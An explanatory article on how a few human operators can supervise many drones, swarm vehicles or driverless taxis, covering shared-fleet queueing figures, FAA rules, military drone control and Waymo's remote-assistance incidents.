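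Researchers at Oregon State University are studying a similar problem at a simulated wildfire. In the university's *Drones for disaster response*, a person is rerouting one of four aircraft to avoid a collision when the "air boss", who coordinates all the uncrewed aircraft at the fire, comes on the radio. The person hears the voice but can't take in the instruction. A supervisor then needs a way to replay the message, or someone else to listen.

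### Sharing a fleet among several people

In m:N operation, where several supervisors share a fleet, a colleague can take over the two air taxis while the supervisor deals with the emergency. Sharing also shortens ordinary queues, because no vehicle waits for a busy supervisor while another supervisor is idle.

The forest-fire example shows how much this can help. Each UAV searched alone for 300 seconds on average and then needed 60 seconds of an operator's time. In the same queueing model, two operators can either have four UAVs each or share all eight:

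| Arrangement | Time per request | Each operator busy | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four UAVs each | 60 seconds | 60% | 39 seconds |
| Eight shared UAVs | 60 seconds | 63% | 19 seconds |
| Eight shared UAVs, with 20 seconds to catch up on each | 80 seconds | 76% | 41 seconds |

When two operators share a fleet, UAVs wait half as long for help, but only if either operator can help any UAV equally quickly. If both need an extra 20 seconds to find out what a UAV has been doing, the advantage disappears and both are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A shared fleet therefore needs a good record of each vehicle's actions and the last operator's instructions to it.

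Sharing UAVs between operators helps most when a problem affects only one operator's UAVs. When the storm in the earlier example hit one operator's four UAVs, the last one waited three minutes while the operator rerouted the others. If a colleague takes over two of the four, the last UAV waits only one minute. But if the storm hits all eight of the two operators' UAVs, the last one waits three minutes whether or not the operators share.

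In OFFSET's last shift, an improvised test of shared control, both commanders directed the swarm at once, one responsible for the west of the town and the other for the east. They had 190 vehicles available and sent out 110. The commander with the sensors stayed below the overload threshold throughout and said that sharing had lowered the workload. The other felt that it had risen, and had to explain orders that might conflict with the colleague's and work out whose order had caused something near the boundary. Neither could see an order that the other was still preparing. Towards the end, both were giving orders in the east and had to coordinate by talking.

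Dividing the town by area avoided most of this coordination but gave up some of the benefit of sharing, since a commander with nothing to do in the west would not automatically help in the east. A team has to choose between fixed responsibilities, which make it clear who is in charge, and a common pool, which makes better use of everyone's time. The air taxis suggest a compromise in which each aircraft has one named supervisor, who can hand it over only when a colleague accepts it.

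The NASA study *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* tested whether automation could help several operators manage their workload while jointly supervising small delivery drones. There is no standard yet for judging such systems. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* describes a working group on m:N operation that was still developing measures of workload, performance and safety in 2025.

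### What US civil rules allow

The Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, known as Part 107, allow a pilot to operate only one aircraft at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), by contrast, describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. The one-aircraft limit dates from a time when a pilot usually flew a small drone with a transmitter while watching it from the ground, and nobody can do that for two drones flying in different directions.

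Under a waiver system, the agency judges each operator's aircraft and procedures individually. It can therefore approve a large fleet of reliable delivery drones without allowing every operator the same number, but each company has to justify its request separately.

In August 2025 the agency proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of their operators. The proposal relies on automated flight and puts more of the responsibility on the company operating the drones. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all of the company's flights, while flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary. The company would train the coordinators, who would not need a pilot's certificate from the agency. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026.

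A flight coordinator's job would be more like the Wing pilots' job than a traditional drone pilot's. Coordinators can only pause departures or order a landing, so they have little need for skill in flying by hand. It is very important that they notice changes in the weather, which the Wing study suggests experienced pilots can be slow to do. Training alone may not fix that, so regulators should also ask how the system draws a coordinator's attention to the few events that require a decision.

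### Police drones and military groups

Some US police departments have waivers that allow one pilot to operate up to four drones, according to manufacturer-sponsored material. Four is the limit, and the number a pilot usually has in the air may be lower. The work is quite different from supervising deliveries because when a drone reaches the scene of an emergency call, somebody has to watch the video and decide, for example, whether a man is holding a telephone or a knife. A pilot can easily supervise three drones on their way to calls while watching a fourth at the scene. Once all four have arrived, the pilot has to divide attention among them unless other officers watch the video.

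Ukrainian developers describe a form of group control for attack drones that has a similar bottleneck. Software flies several drones to an area and holds them there until the operator takes over each in turn and flies the final approach by hand. If three drones arrive together and each approach takes 90 seconds, the third has to wait three minutes, which drains its battery and gives the enemy time to find it. Group control can therefore save operators a great deal of time on long flights, but the rate of attack still depends on how fast one person can fly the drones in. Automating the final approach would remove this limit, but it would also remove the operator's chance to call off an attack on the wrong target.

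The Pentagon wants to command larger and more varied groups of vehicles. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a prize competition that opened in January 2026, seeks software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many vehicles. This would spare the commander the menus that OFFSET commanders had to work through, but a short order leaves more for the software to decide. If a commander says "watch the bridge", the software has to choose how many aircraft to send, how close they should go and whether they may leave another task unfinished. The commander should see those choices before the aircraft move. The competition is not evidence that one person can supervise such a group, since it only describes what the Pentagon wants to buy.

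### Driverless cars that ask for help

Waymo's driverless taxis are a large civilian example of m:N supervision on the ground. According to Waymo, when a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker, who views the surroundings through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. The software normally keeps control of the car. A few people can support many cars this way because they only attend to cars that have requested help.

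The arrangement depends on the car recognising that it needs help. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company said nobody was hurt. If a car misreads a closure as an open road, nothing prompts the car to ask for help or the staff to look. More staff would not solve this. The company would need an independent check, such as a list of closures from the highway authority, or a rule that a car must ask before passing a police vehicle that is blocking traffic.

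Freeways also remove the advantage that ground vehicles usually have over aircraft, the ability to stop and wait for an operator's answer. A taxi can do this on a side street, but stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash. The car has to keep moving safely until the answer comes, much like a UAV that circles while it waits.

Many cars may also need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent staff requests for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

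Suppose 1,000 cars each send their supervisors one question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them keeps about four people busy on average, so a staff of ten is more than enough. If a power cut makes each car send a question every ten minutes, the same fleet needs 50 people, and a staff of ten falls further behind every minute.

Keeping 40 extra people ready for a rare event would be expensive. But the cars' requests are nearly identical, so a supervisor could give one answer to the whole fleet, as a swarm commander would. After the power cut, Waymo said that it would give its cars information about outages so that they could act more decisively. If an instruction to the whole fleet is wrong, however, every car makes the same mistake. The company could send it to a few cars first and watch how they handle the next junction.
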